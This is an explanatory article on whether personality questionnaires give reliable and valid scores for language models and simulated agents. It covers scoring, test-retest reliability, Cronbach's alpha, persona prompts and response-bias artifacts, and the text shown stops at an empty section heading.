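# Measuring personality and social behaviour in interacting language-model agents: validity and reliability

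## Traits, questionnaires and simulated agents

Personality tests for language models come from psychology almost unchanged. A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers give the model statements from a human personality questionnaire, collect its ratings and add them up as they would a person's. Increasingly, they do the same with agents. An agent is a language model together with its instructions, memory and accumulated history, and in many studies agents talk, bargain or work with one another. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Large language model psychometrics* and name the field after psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement.

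In psychology, a trait is an enduring tendency, such as shyness, and a state is a passing condition, such as nerves before an exam. Psychologists can't observe traits directly, so they infer them from samples of behaviour, including answers on questionnaires. The best-known scheme, the Big Five, describes differences between people using five broad traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (diligence and order), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low moods). A high extraversion score therefore means "more extraverted than most people", but there is no obvious population to compare a single language model with.

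Careful researchers therefore use "personality" in a weaker sense for models. Ye and colleagues use it to mean only systematic patterns in a model's output, and *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) defines it as a model's pattern of questionnaire responses. The second definition claims little, but personality in this sense cannot explain a model's behaviour outside the questionnaire until someone shows that the responses are related to that behaviour.

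### Building and scoring a questionnaire

The 50-item Big Five questionnaire from IPIP, the International Personality Item Pool, is in the public domain and shows the usual construction. It has ten short statements for each trait. The respondent rates each statement from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate) as a self-description. On a forward-keyed item, agreement indicates more of the trait; on a reverse-keyed item, agreement indicates less of it. Under the IPIP scoring rule, answers to forward-keyed items count as they stand, and the scorer flips the others, so that 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4 (six minus the answer). The scale score is the sum. Here are invented answers to the extraversion items:

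| Statement | Keying | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | forward | 3 | 3 |
| Feel comfortable around people | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Start conversations | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | forward | 3 | 3 |
| Don't mind being the center of attention | forward | 2 | 2 |
| Don't talk a lot | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Keep in the background | reverse | 3 | 3 |
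| Have little to say | reverse | 1 | 5 |
| Don't like to draw attention to myself | reverse | 4 | 2 |
| Am quiet around strangers | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **34** |

The possible range is 10 to 50, so 34 is a little above the middle. IPIP mixes the traits throughout the questionnaire and alternates the keying so that respondents attend to the content. Someone who ticks 4 for every item scores 30 for extraversion, the midpoint, because the five forward and five reverse items cancel out. The same answers give 24 for emotional stability (neuroticism reversed), which has two forward items and eight reverse ones. That score would suggest a slightly nervous person, but here it results only from ticking 4 every time.

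According to IPIP, item order and the number of response options matter little, but this guidance is based on experience with people. Respondents are also told to compare themselves with others of their own sex and roughly their own age, and it is unclear what comparison a language model could be making.

The Big Five Inventory is a shorter questionnaire, with 44 items in the version that the University of Wisconsin's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* guide describes. A ten-item version has two items per trait. For extraversion, these are "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable" in the wording that the publisher Macmillan prints. Ten items are convenient when eight agents have to answer before and after a long simulation, but using so few has a statistical drawback.

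### From instructions to shared history

A simulation starts with written instructions. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) populated a small virtual town with 25 agents and gave each a paragraph about a character's job, family and acquaintances. Their software stored each phrase of the paragraph as an initial memory. At each time step, the model generated a line describing the character's next action, and the software carried it out. When two characters met, they could start a conversation, and the model generated each reply from text that included the preceding utterances.

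All of this goes into a dated list of records in plain English. The list soon becomes too long for the model to process at once, so the software scores each record for recency, importance (rated from 1 to 10 by the model) and relevance to the current situation. It adds the three scores and puts the top-ranked records into the next prompt. Two or three times per simulated day, the model also generates "reflections", general conclusions drawn from recent records, which join the list as new records.

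The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, and only its input text changes. After two simulated days with other agents, an agent works from its original paragraph plus a selection of what it and others have said. After enough conversation, the selection can easily outweigh the paragraph.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) uses a simpler design that is easier to measure. Eight copies of one model discuss how to divide a budget. In each round, the software updates every agent's memory from the previous round's conversations, and then the agents talk in four pairs, with six turns per pair. The researchers then ask any scheduled questions, and the software saves the results. Thirty rounds make 720 turns. A run is one such simulation, started independently and completed with all its agents.

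A researcher can give the questionnaire at several points in this process. Before the first conversation, the answers can depend only on the model, its instructions and chance. Zheng and colleagues test at that point and again after round 30, and take the difference. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) also tests during the conversation, at turns 6, 12 and 18 of an 18-turn exchange, which can show whether a change comes early or builds up.

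It also matters what happens to the answers afterwards, because a questionnaire left in memory could influence what an agent does next. Zheng and colleagues keep their questions out of the agents' history and memory, so that the simulation continues as if nobody had asked. In *Lyfe Agents* (2023), the software updates an agent's memory between interview questions, and the interview becomes part of the history that later answers draw on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) deliberately makes measurement part of the treatment. At each checkpoint, a separate model compares the agent's current ratings with the target ratings and writes a correction for the agent's next reply.

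### Whose score is it?

An agent's extraversion score after a long simulation could describe the underlying model, the persona (the character or set of traits the agent is told to adopt), the agent with its particular history, or the group.

*GenPT* (2026) formally defines the examinee as a model under a specific persona, and the persona determines the correct result. On this definition, a good test recovers what the instructions already contained. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues told seven models to portray people with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and also tested the models without a persona. The persona condition accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-report scores across separate conversations, and the choice of model for 0.3%. The scores therefore reflect the researchers' prompts far more than differences between the models. Learning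 about the model itself requires a condition without a persona. *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation that tracks how agents revise descriptions of their own identity, lists such a condition among the comparisons it still needs.

The effect of an agent's history is easiest to isolate by comparing copies. If two agents share a model, a persona and every setting, any later difference between them must come from their experiences since then or from randomness in text generation. A group's score may be either an average over its members or a property that no single member has, such as the spread of their answers. Because members of a group influence each other, Zheng and colleagues count each run as one observation, so eight runs with eight agents each give eight data points, not 64.

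Which of these scores a study needs depends on its purpose. Some researchers want to understand the models themselves. *AI Psychometrics* assumes that models acquire traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the human writing in their training data, and that these traits may influence how the models behave in use. Such a trait can be worth measuring even if it resembles nothing in humans. Other researchers want stand-ins for people. Park and colleagues offer their townspeople as believable proxies for human behaviour, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* points to populations that researchers can seldom recruit in sufficient numbers. If an agent told to play a beginner starts answering like an expert, the lapse ruins a simulated lesson, but it is a finding for someone studying the model.

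Language-model agents that stand in for people need extra evidence of validity, because their scores have to mean what the same scores mean in people. Ye and colleagues call this construct equivalence and compare it to the problem of using a questionnaire from one culture in another without checking that its concepts apply there. A believable character is not enough to establish this equivalence.

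### Reliability

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. The most direct form is test-retest reliability. *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* (Qin, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) follows the US Food and Drug Administration in defining it as the "stability of scores over time when no change is expected". This condition is hard to meet with interacting agents, because an agent retested after a conversation has a new history. A different score may then reflect drift (a real change over the course of the simulation) as well as noise. To exclude drift, the retest has to start from the same saved state as the first test.

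The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In simplified form it is a share of variance:

ICC = variance between subjects / (variance between subjects + variance from a shift between occasions + error variance)

This is the version for absolute agreement, which Qin and colleagues recommend for retests. Another version, for consistency, leaves the shift out. If three agents score 20, 30 and 40 on the first occasion and 25, 35 and 45 on the second, the consistency ICC is 1, because their order and the distances between them are unchanged. The agreement ICC is 0.89, because all three scores have risen by five points. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat such a gap between the two ICCs as a sign of a systematic shift. In a simulation, that shift may be what the researcher is looking for, and reporting only consistency would hide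 it.

If the agents instead score 28, 30 and 32 and move up by the same five points, agreement falls to 0.24 because their initial scores are closer together. Qin and colleagues warn that the ICC can be low when subjects vary little, however good the instrument, and copies of one model are likely to vary little. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* takes the customary labels from a guideline by Koo and Li, which calls an ICC poor below 0.5, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.9 and excellent above that. These labels mean little unless the spread of scores is also reported.

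Internal consistency needs only one sitting. It is the degree to which the items of one scale rise and fall together across respondents, after the scorer has flipped the reverse-keyed ones. The standard index is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form depends on two numbers, the number of items k and their mean correlation r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With ten items and a mean inter-item correlation (r) of 0.3, alpha is 3 / 3.7, or 0.81. IPIP's ten-item Industriousness scale for humans has the same mean correlation and alpha. With two items and the same r, alpha is 0.6 / 1.3, or 0.46, only because there are fewer items. The ten-item questionnaire uses only two items per trait, so it has this drawback. Two items would have to correlate at about 0.68 to reach an alpha of 0.81.

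Cronbach's alpha is based on correlations between items across respondents, so researchers testing a language model must decide what counts as a respondent. A single model that gives the same answers every time produces no variance, so these correlations can't be calculated. Ye and colleagues report that researchers often treat the model as a population by running it under many different persona prompts and counting each as a respondent. The resulting alpha describes that collection of prompts, and a single agent in a simulation may not answer as coherently.

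A high alpha does not show what the items measure. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* notes that lengthening a test raises the coefficient whether or not the test is homogeneous, and that a very high value may mean that some items repeat the same question in different words. Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, gives an example with 37 students and three statements about outperforming one's classmates. Alpha fell from 0.90 to 0.79 after a correction for the overlap in wording. Items can also correlate because respondents share a response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale or to pick one labelled option whatever the item says.

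### Validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning given to a score. Structural validity concerns whether the correlations among items match the traits the questionnaire is meant to measure. If it measures five traits, the items for each trait, such as extraversion, should correlate more with each other than with the items for the other four. Researchers check this with factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of dimensions that underlie many correlated answers. Alpha cannot test this because its calculation assumes that the items are already grouped correctly.

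Convergent validity is the degree to which two different measures of the same trait agree. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people fill in the 50-item IPIP questionnaire and talk to a language model that estimated their Big Five scores. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.38 to 0.58, depending on the trait, which the paper describes as moderate and which means the two methods share about 14% to 34% of their variance. The same check applies to agents, and the measures can disagree badly. When Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues tested seven models without a persona, the models' self-reports averaged 14.7 on an ADHD index that runs from 0 to 36. Three of the models also rated workday stories written by all seven, and those ratings averaged 2.2 on the same index.

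Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts behaviour measured separately, which might be job performance for a person, or how often an agent opens a conversation or how much it concedes in a negotiation. Researchers have to measure an agent's behaviour from the record of what it did, because a second questionnaire could repeat the errors of the first. In classical test theory, which treats a score as a true value plus random error, the correlation between a score and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. With alpha as the estimate of reliability, the maximum correlation is 0.90 for the ten-item scale above and 0.68 for the two-item one, even if the researcher measures the behaviour without error.

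## Whether repeated questionnaires give the same score

A language model can give different ratings when it repeats a questionnaire, even if its instructions and history are identical. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities.

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave the Big Five Inventory 20 times each to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The standard deviation of a model's trait scores, roughly their typical distance from the mean, was between 0.11 and 0.39 on a five-point scale. GPT-5 averaged 3.10 for extraversion with a standard deviation of 0.37, so two runs could easily differ by half a point. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, affected the spread of scores but hardly changed the mean.

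Single answers are much less stable than averages. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) tests 50 models with questionnaires in which some items occur twice. Three items occurred twice with exactly the same prompt. The models repeated their answer in 70.5% of the usable pairs, and the first and second answers correlated at 0.55. Another 35 items occurred in two different questionnaires with the same response scale. When each model's answers were averaged over all 35 items, the first and second averages correlated at 0.915.

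Averaging would produce much of this gap. The formula for alpha also gives the reliability of an average of k answers, if r is the correlation between single answers and their errors are independent. With r at 0.55, the average of ten answers has a reliability of 5.5 / 5.95, or 0.92. An agent in a simulation usually answers each item once and then goes back to talking, so its score is not averaged over repeated answers. To get an average, a researcher can copy the agent's saved state, question each copy separately and then delete the copies.

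High correlations between runs are easy to obtain for whole models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model scores correlated at 0.965 or more across runs. The paper distinguishes this from human retest reliability, where memory, mood and circumstances add noise. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) avoids the term "test-retest". Its procedure keeps everything about a simulated respondent fixed and repeats only the random draw, which gave average correlations of 0.63 to 0.69.

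Repeatability also depends on the model. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer two survey questions ten times for each of 340 simulated respondents. The ICC was 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini, but 0.97 or 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. A high ICC here means that a model answers consistently, but those answers may still be wrong for the respondent.

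Some published scores look stable because the researchers selected them for stability. *PTCBENCH* (2026) runs each assessment three times, accepts a score only if the ICC exceeds 0.8, and automatically repeats the rest. The threshold applies to the average of three runs, so by the formula above, a single-run reliability of 0.57 is enough to reach it. A reader also needs to know how many assessments failed the first time.

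### Repeated sittings in Russian

The November 2026 study *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* gave 22 models 11 Russian-language questionnaires, three times at each available temperature setting. The prompt told the model that it was a human taking a psychological questionnaire and should give the first answer that came to mind. Scores on two broad personality questionnaires, one of them a Big Five inventory, varied little, while depression and anxiety scores varied most.

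The paper compares this with people, whose symptoms come and go faster than their traits. But some of the difference comes from how the study measures variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. When a model denies nearly every symptom, its mean is close to zero, so small changes in score produce large values. GPT-5.4-mini took the questionnaires nine times, and its highest value was 300%. Nine scores of zero or above can produce that value only if eight of them are zero. GPT-5.5 took them six times, and its maximum of 245% likewise requires five zeros. In both cases, a single nonzero score produced the extreme value. The paper acknowledges that low means inflate the measure, but it interprets some of the extreme values as substantial variability.

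The stability of the scores also depended on the questionnaire. Extraversion was among the more variable scores on the Eysenck Personality Inventory, an older test, but the Big Five inventory, which also measures extraversion, gave very stable scores. The researchers varied only the temperature and ran every test in Russian, so their results don't show whether the language affects the score.

### Temperature zero

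Researchers often set the temperature to zero to remove random variation. The model computes a number z for each possible answer, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities using the temperature T:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / sum over all answers j of exp(z(j) / T)

As T approaches zero, the answer with the largest z takes all the probability. The same prompt then yields the same answer practically every time. But suppose that swapping two earlier items slightly changes the probabilities for a later one, as in this invented example at T = 1:

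| Item order | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Rating 5 | Mean of many draws | Answer at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 41% | 39% | 10% | 3.49 | 3 |
| Two items swapped | 10% | 39% | 41% | 10% | 3.51 | 4 |

The mean changes by 0.02, while the answer at temperature zero changes by a whole point. A hundred repetitions at temperature zero in either order would agree perfectly, but they would be copies of one observation and wouldn't show how close the model was to giving the other answer. A reliable score has to stay stable under every change that shouldn't matter, and temperature zero removes only one of those changes, the random draw.

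### Order, wording and conversation history

Early studies disagreed about how much the other changes matter. According to Mercer, Martin and Swatton's *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025), Gupta and colleagues considered personality scores unreliable because models answered multiple-choice questions unreliably. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found stable scores for three models when they varied the instructions, wording, language, labels and order, in 2,500 combinations according to *Humanizing LLMs* (2025). *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), however, reported high volatility.

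Tosato, Helbling and colleagues presented a larger test, PERSIST, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* at the AAAI conference in 2026. They report 25 models in the abstract and 29 in the methods section, but their main comparisons use 23 open models with 1 to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 items on manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. The software asked one item at a time, kept the earlier questions and answers in the prompt, and repeated this 250 times with the items in a new random order each time. The temperature was zero except in the reasoning experiments, so the random draw of words can't account for the differences between repetitions outside those experiments.

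The main measure was the standard deviation of answers to the same item. It fell as models got larger, but still exceeded 0.3 points on the five-point scale for models with over 400 billion parameters. Larger models also gave more extreme and more socially desirable answers. This may explain part of the fall because, as Tosato and colleagues point out, scores near the end of a scale have less room to vary.

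Item order had an effect only because earlier items stayed in the prompt. Reordering changes nothing when each item gets a fresh prompt, so PERSIST isolated the effect of history by using reworded items, with and without the preceding exchange. History made the answers of the 19 models below 50 billion parameters much more variable, but it made the four larger models more consistent, perhaps because they can use their earlier answers as a guide. This history contained only questionnaire items and no conversations with other agents, which change the prompt far more.

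For the wording test, a model wrote 100 versions of each item and two researchers checked them. Rewording made the four largest models significantly more variable, but not the smaller ones. Two phrasings rarely mean exactly the same thing, so a model that responds to the difference is not necessarily making a mistake.

The instability may also come from the human content of the items. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, conclude that human tests need adaptation before use on language models. Tosato and colleagues adapted such items, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but scores on the adapted questionnaires varied about as much as on the originals (p = 0.29). Nobody had validated the new items, which may have their own problems, but human-specific wording does not seem to be the main cause of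 the instability.

Answers varied less when the model played a Buddhist monk than when it played the usual assistant, and more when it played someone with schizophrenia. The abstract extends the second finding to "misaligned personas" in general. With the schizophrenia persona, some of the variation may be part of the role, since a model portraying disorganised thinking might well give erratic answers.

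Step-by-step reasoning before each answer also generally increased the variability. These tests ran at temperature 0.6 because reasoning models work poorly at zero. The researchers suggest that the model generates a different justification in each run and that the rating follows from it. In most models where they could measure it, reasoning also raised the probability assigned to the chosen answer. High confidence in an answer therefore does not reliably predict that the model will repeat it.

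Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour, but their figures don't establish this. If errors are independent, a standard deviation of 0.3 per item shrinks to 0.1 for the average of nine items. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* uses a human comparison sample in which scores have standard deviations of 0.66 to 0.90, so an error of 0.1 would rarely make it hard to tell two of these people apart. But one odd early answer can influence several later ones, so the errors may not be independent. Even an error of 0.1 is serious in an experiment with copies of one model, because the effect of interaction may be no larger.

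### Changing the language

It is less clear that a score should stay the same when the language changes. *AIPsychoBench* compares scores in several languages with scores on the same scales in English. The largest difference was in Arabic, where scores on a scale about God's love as a source of self-worth were higher by an average of 20.2% of the maximum, or about one point on a five-point item. A plausible reason is that religion is written about differently in Arabic training text than in English. The model's answers may then be consistent with the training text in each language, while its score depends on the language the researcher picked.

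Scores on less obviously cultural traits also vary with the test language. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* simulated 829 people with GPT-4 and tested them in six languages. Mean extraversion, on a scale from 0 to 6, was 2.21 in Spanish and 3.25 in Turkish. Mean psychoticism, a trait associated with tough-mindedness, ranged from 0.39 in Hebrew to 2.11 in Slovak. In every language, the simulated people were far more introverted than the real Spanish sample, whose mean extraversion was 4.56.

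Translating a questionnaire can change what its items mean, and if a translator chooses a harsher adjective, every answer to that item can shift. In a simulation with agents that speak different languages, the translations alone could make the agents appear to differ in personality.

### Agents with a written personality

Agents with assigned personas often look very reliable. *Elder-Sim* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates older adults and health workers for care research. Six agents, three of each kind, responded five times to each of ten scenarios, such as a family conflict or reluctance to take medicine. The researchers scored each response on the Big Five with a rubric. With only a persona description in the prompt, the average alpha was 0.70 and the retest ICC was 0.86.

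Adding long-term memory barely changed alpha. A structured account of the agent's beliefs and coping habits, modelled on cognitive behavioural therapy, raised alpha to 0.89 and the ICC to 0.92. With additional training on data from a survey of older people in China, alpha was 0.94 and the ICC was 0.96. The trained version started from a model with 7 billion parameters, while the platform's default model had 14 billion, so training may not have been the only difference.

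Each agent's file already contains the scores that the test is meant to recover. The file for one agent, a 72-year-old retired teacher, lists 2.0 for extraversion and 4.0 for neuroticism and describes him as reluctant to discuss emotional topics. A short program that printed the numbers in the file would have a perfect ICC. The researchers also gave older adults and health workers different typical profiles, which widens the spread of scores and so raises the ICC. The results are good evidence that the model can keep to a written role when given the same scenarios again, but no evidence of a disposition beyond the file. The same caution applies to self-reports that hold steady during a conversation, such as those collected by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, in which agents' average scores moved by at most 0.2 points between turns 6 and 18.

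Mercer and colleagues left more for the model to fill in. They recreated the 2004 study behind HEXACO, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility, replacing its 310 human participants with 310 GPT-4 agents, each with a short biography. One biography describes an 18-year-old personal trainer as "Motivated", "Disciplined" and sometimes too competitive, and adds little beyond a few hobbies. GPT-4 had to use this to rate him on 1,710 adjectives, so most of his ratings must come from what GPT-4 associates with young personal trainers.

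The researchers then used factor analysis to sort the adjectives into groups. When they used six groups, as in the human study, three had alphas above 0.9 and three had negative alphas. A negative alpha means that a group's adjectives, as scored, tend to move in opposite directions. Ten groups worked better, with an average alpha of 0.73, although individual values ranged from 0.33 to 0.96. Several of the ten resembled HEXACO traits, but two others, which the researchers named "Unheroic" and "Unartistic", had no clear human counterpart.

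Seven adjectives, including "homicidal" and "sadistic", had to be removed because all 310 agents gave them the same rating. Such answers are perfectly repeatable but can't distinguish one agent from another.

The agents also filled in the standard 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. Across the six traits, questionnaire scores and adjective scores correlated at 0.76 on average, ignoring the sign (most of the adjective groups describe the low end of a trait). Mercer and colleagues then gave the same biographies to other models and compared their questionnaire scores with GPT-4's adjective scores. The average correlation was 0.75 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.72 for Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, but only 0.22 for the much smaller Llama 3.2. If the agreement had come from a disposition peculiar to GPT-4, replacing it with Claude or Phi-4 should have weakened the correlation considerably. Most of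 the agreement must therefore come from the biographies and from stereotypes that the more capable models share.

A few words in the persona prompt also apparently determined whether an honesty trait emerged in another set of biographies. GPT-4 had given these characters only mild faults, such as bad time management, and no honesty trait emerged from their ratings. After the researchers corrected the prompt, the faults became more serious (one pet carer "has a manipulative side"), and dishonesty was the first group to appear. The second population also had a wider range of jobs, but Mercer and colleagues consider the change in faults the most likely explanation.

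Agents with longer biographies also tended to be more consistent. Mercer and colleagues checked whether an agent that accepted an adjective rejected its opposite, using 342 pairs such as "kind" and "unkind". Agents averaged 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest-scoring pair was "derogatory" and "underogatory", at 0.06, because most agents rejected both words. "Underogatory" is so rare that GPT-4 probably misread it.

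In a more direct comparison, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that openness scores from separate sessions under the same persona label correlated at 0.61. Personas made openness scores about ten times as stable but hardly affected the stability of conscientiousness scores. The paper attributes this difference to personas stabilising the traits that their content expresses most readily. A researcher looking for a disposition that the persona text did not supply would have to test traits that the text leaves open, and then vary both its wording and the model. If a score stayed the same under new wording but changed with the model, that would be evidence of a tendency in the model itself.

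## Whether the answers reflect a trait or a habit of answering

A tendency that belongs to the model itself may still be only a habit of answering, such as agreeing with most statements. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough case that some scores measure more than such habits, in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, covers 18 models.

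### The case for valid scores

The researchers simulated 1,250 respondents with each model by combining 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer options. Each prompt told the model to match one of the biographies, for example that of someone who works in an animal shelter and loves mushroom ravioli. Each simulated respondent answered 419 items from the 300-item IPIP-NEO (a long Big Five questionnaire), the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. The software presented each item in a fresh prompt and recorded the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability, so neither item order nor random sampling could affect the results.

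The biographies contain details about hobbies, food and relatives but little about personality. Differences between the 1,250 respondents therefore come from what the model associates with these details and from how the prompt's wording and layout affect its answers.

Models with instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions) gave highly consistent answers. For Google's instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 62B, alpha and two similar indices averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. For the untuned PaLM 62B, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. Convergent validity followed the same pattern. Scores for the same trait on the two Big Five questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average in GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM, but at about zero in the untuned Llama 2 models.

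A test of extraversion should also correlate only weakly with tests of other traits, a property called discriminant validity. The researchers wanted each trait's correlation with its counterpart on the other questionnaire to exceed its correlations with the other four traits by at least 0.40 on average. The difference was 0.51 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.48 for GPT-4o, but only 0.28 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo's matching traits correlated at 0.84, so its non-matching traits correlated at 0.56 on average, ignoring the sign. Even for GPT-4o, which met the threshold, the non-matching traits correlated at 0.42. This may be because some of the simulated people gave more flattering answers than others on every trait.

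To test criterion validity, the researchers checked whether Big Five scores were related to scores on the 11 other tests in the ways already found in people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for instance, conscientiousness correlated with valuing achievement (0.74) and conformity (0.73). The 11 tests are also questionnaires, and Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that two measures can agree because they share a method. They therefore added a writing task. Its prompts described personality directly, with adjectives such as "silent" or "talkative" and qualifiers such as "extremely", and set one trait at a time to one of nine levels. Four models wrote social media posts from these prompts, and a separate program estimated each author's traits from the text. Questionnaire scores and text estimates correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

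The comparison with people favours the models. The questionnaire and post prompts used the same adjectives, so a model told to be extremely anxious rated itself as anxious and also wrote anxious posts, following an instruction that human participants never receive. The prompts also covered the whole range from extremely low to extremely high, and a wider spread of scores raises a correlation. As with the simulated older adults in *Elder-Sim*, the result mainly shows that models can follow a personality instruction consistently, here across two tasks.

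Models followed personality instructions less well when several traits changed at once. Flan-PaLM 540B's median score rose by an average of 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, when the prompt changed a single trait from its lowest to its highest level. When the prompt set all five traits to extremes, the two best models' scores differed by at least 2.5 points on average between high and low, while two small models' high and low scores were not clearly distinct. Simulated agents usually have complete personalities, so the five-trait results better indicate what a researcher can expect from a persona.

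### An equation for a single answer

A habit of answering can pass for a trait because both make answers systematic. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two with an equation for a single answer:

answer = m + k × (θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ (theta) is the respondent's trait level, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is positive if the respondent leans towards agreement and negative if it leans towards disagreement. Since k multiplies only the trait term, the trait moves answers to forward and reverse items in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction.

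Take a five-point scale with m = 3 and a fairly extraverted respondent with θ = 4 and b = 0.5. Ignoring noise, forward items average 3 + 1 + 0.5, or 4.5, and reverse items average 3 − 1 + 0.5, or 2.5. The scorer flips the reverse answers, and 6 − 2.5 is 3.5. A questionnaire with only forward items therefore scores the trait at 4.5, and one with only reverse items scores it at 3.5. If half the items are of each kind, the bias cancels and the score is 4, the true value. In general, the expected score is θ + (1 − 2p) × b, where p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items:

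| Reverse-keyed items | Score for θ = 4, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| none | 4.5 |
| 20% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 4.0 |
| 80% | 3.7 |
| all | 3.5 |

Eight of the ten emotional stability items in the 50-item IPIP questionnaire are reverse-scored, so bias alone would lower this respondent's score on that scale by 0.3 points.

The trait and the bias can also be estimated from the raw forward and reverse averages. The trait estimate is the midpoint plus half the difference between the two averages, or 3 + (4.5 − 2.5) / 2 = 4. The bias estimate is half their sum minus the midpoint, or (4.5 + 2.5) / 2 − 3 = 0.5. A model that answers 4 to everything has an estimated trait of 3 and an estimated bias of 1, so its answers contain no information about the trait.

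The equation is less accurate near the ends of the scale. A respondent with θ = 5 and b = 0.5 can't answer 5.5 to a forward item, so the forward average stays at 5 while the reverse average rises to 1.5. The formulas then give a trait of 4.75 and a bias of 0.25, half its real size. Agents with extreme personas would often have this problem.

Meyer and colleagues use the term "response orthogonality" for the presence of items on which trait and bias favour opposite answers, and they measure it by the proportion of reverse-keyed items. The idea also applies to behavioural tasks. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe lottery and a risky one, and the risky one is always option B. An agent that prefers risk and an agent that prefers option B, whatever it contains, will make the same choices. If the risky lottery is sometimes option A, their choices will differ on those trials.

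### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Comparing many respondents shows whether the trait or the answering bias varies more among them. If the trait varies more, respondents with high averages on forward items tend to have low raw averages on reverse items, so the two averages correlate negatively. If the bias varies more, the two averages rise and fall together and correlate positively. The covariance between them equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait.

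Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models, each without a persona and with every item in a fresh prompt at temperature zero. They compared the answers with existing data from 20,993 people. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. The correlations had opposite signs on all five traits:

| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
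| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

Under the equation, the bias accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the systematic variance between respondents, where r is the correlation in the table. For neuroticism, that is 84% in models and 9% in people. Across the five traits, it is 81–90% in models and 9–16% in people. Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items, but the correlations across the remaining models are still between 0.55 and 0.74.

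These percentages describe the differences between respondents, not the composition of any one answer. If all models had nearly the same level of extraversion, even a small bias would account for most of the differences between them. The size of the bias therefore matters as well as the share of the differences it explains.

Among the 46 open models (1 to 70 billion parameters), larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between size and absolute bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits and was not statistically significant for any of them. With 46 models, however, a correlation has to reach about −0.29 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. The ten proprietary models, which include three versions of Claude and three of GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open ones. Their median bias matched people's on agreeableness and conscientiousness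 and was roughly twice as large as people's on openness and extraversion.

The paper concludes that even the most capable models remain outside the human range. This conclusion depends partly on a second comparison, between each model and the average of all people, which Meyer and colleagues prefer because averaging removes noise. But averaging also cancels out opposing biases, so the average looks less biased than most individuals. The best models come close to the typical individual on two or three of the five traits.

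### Reliability that depends on the keying

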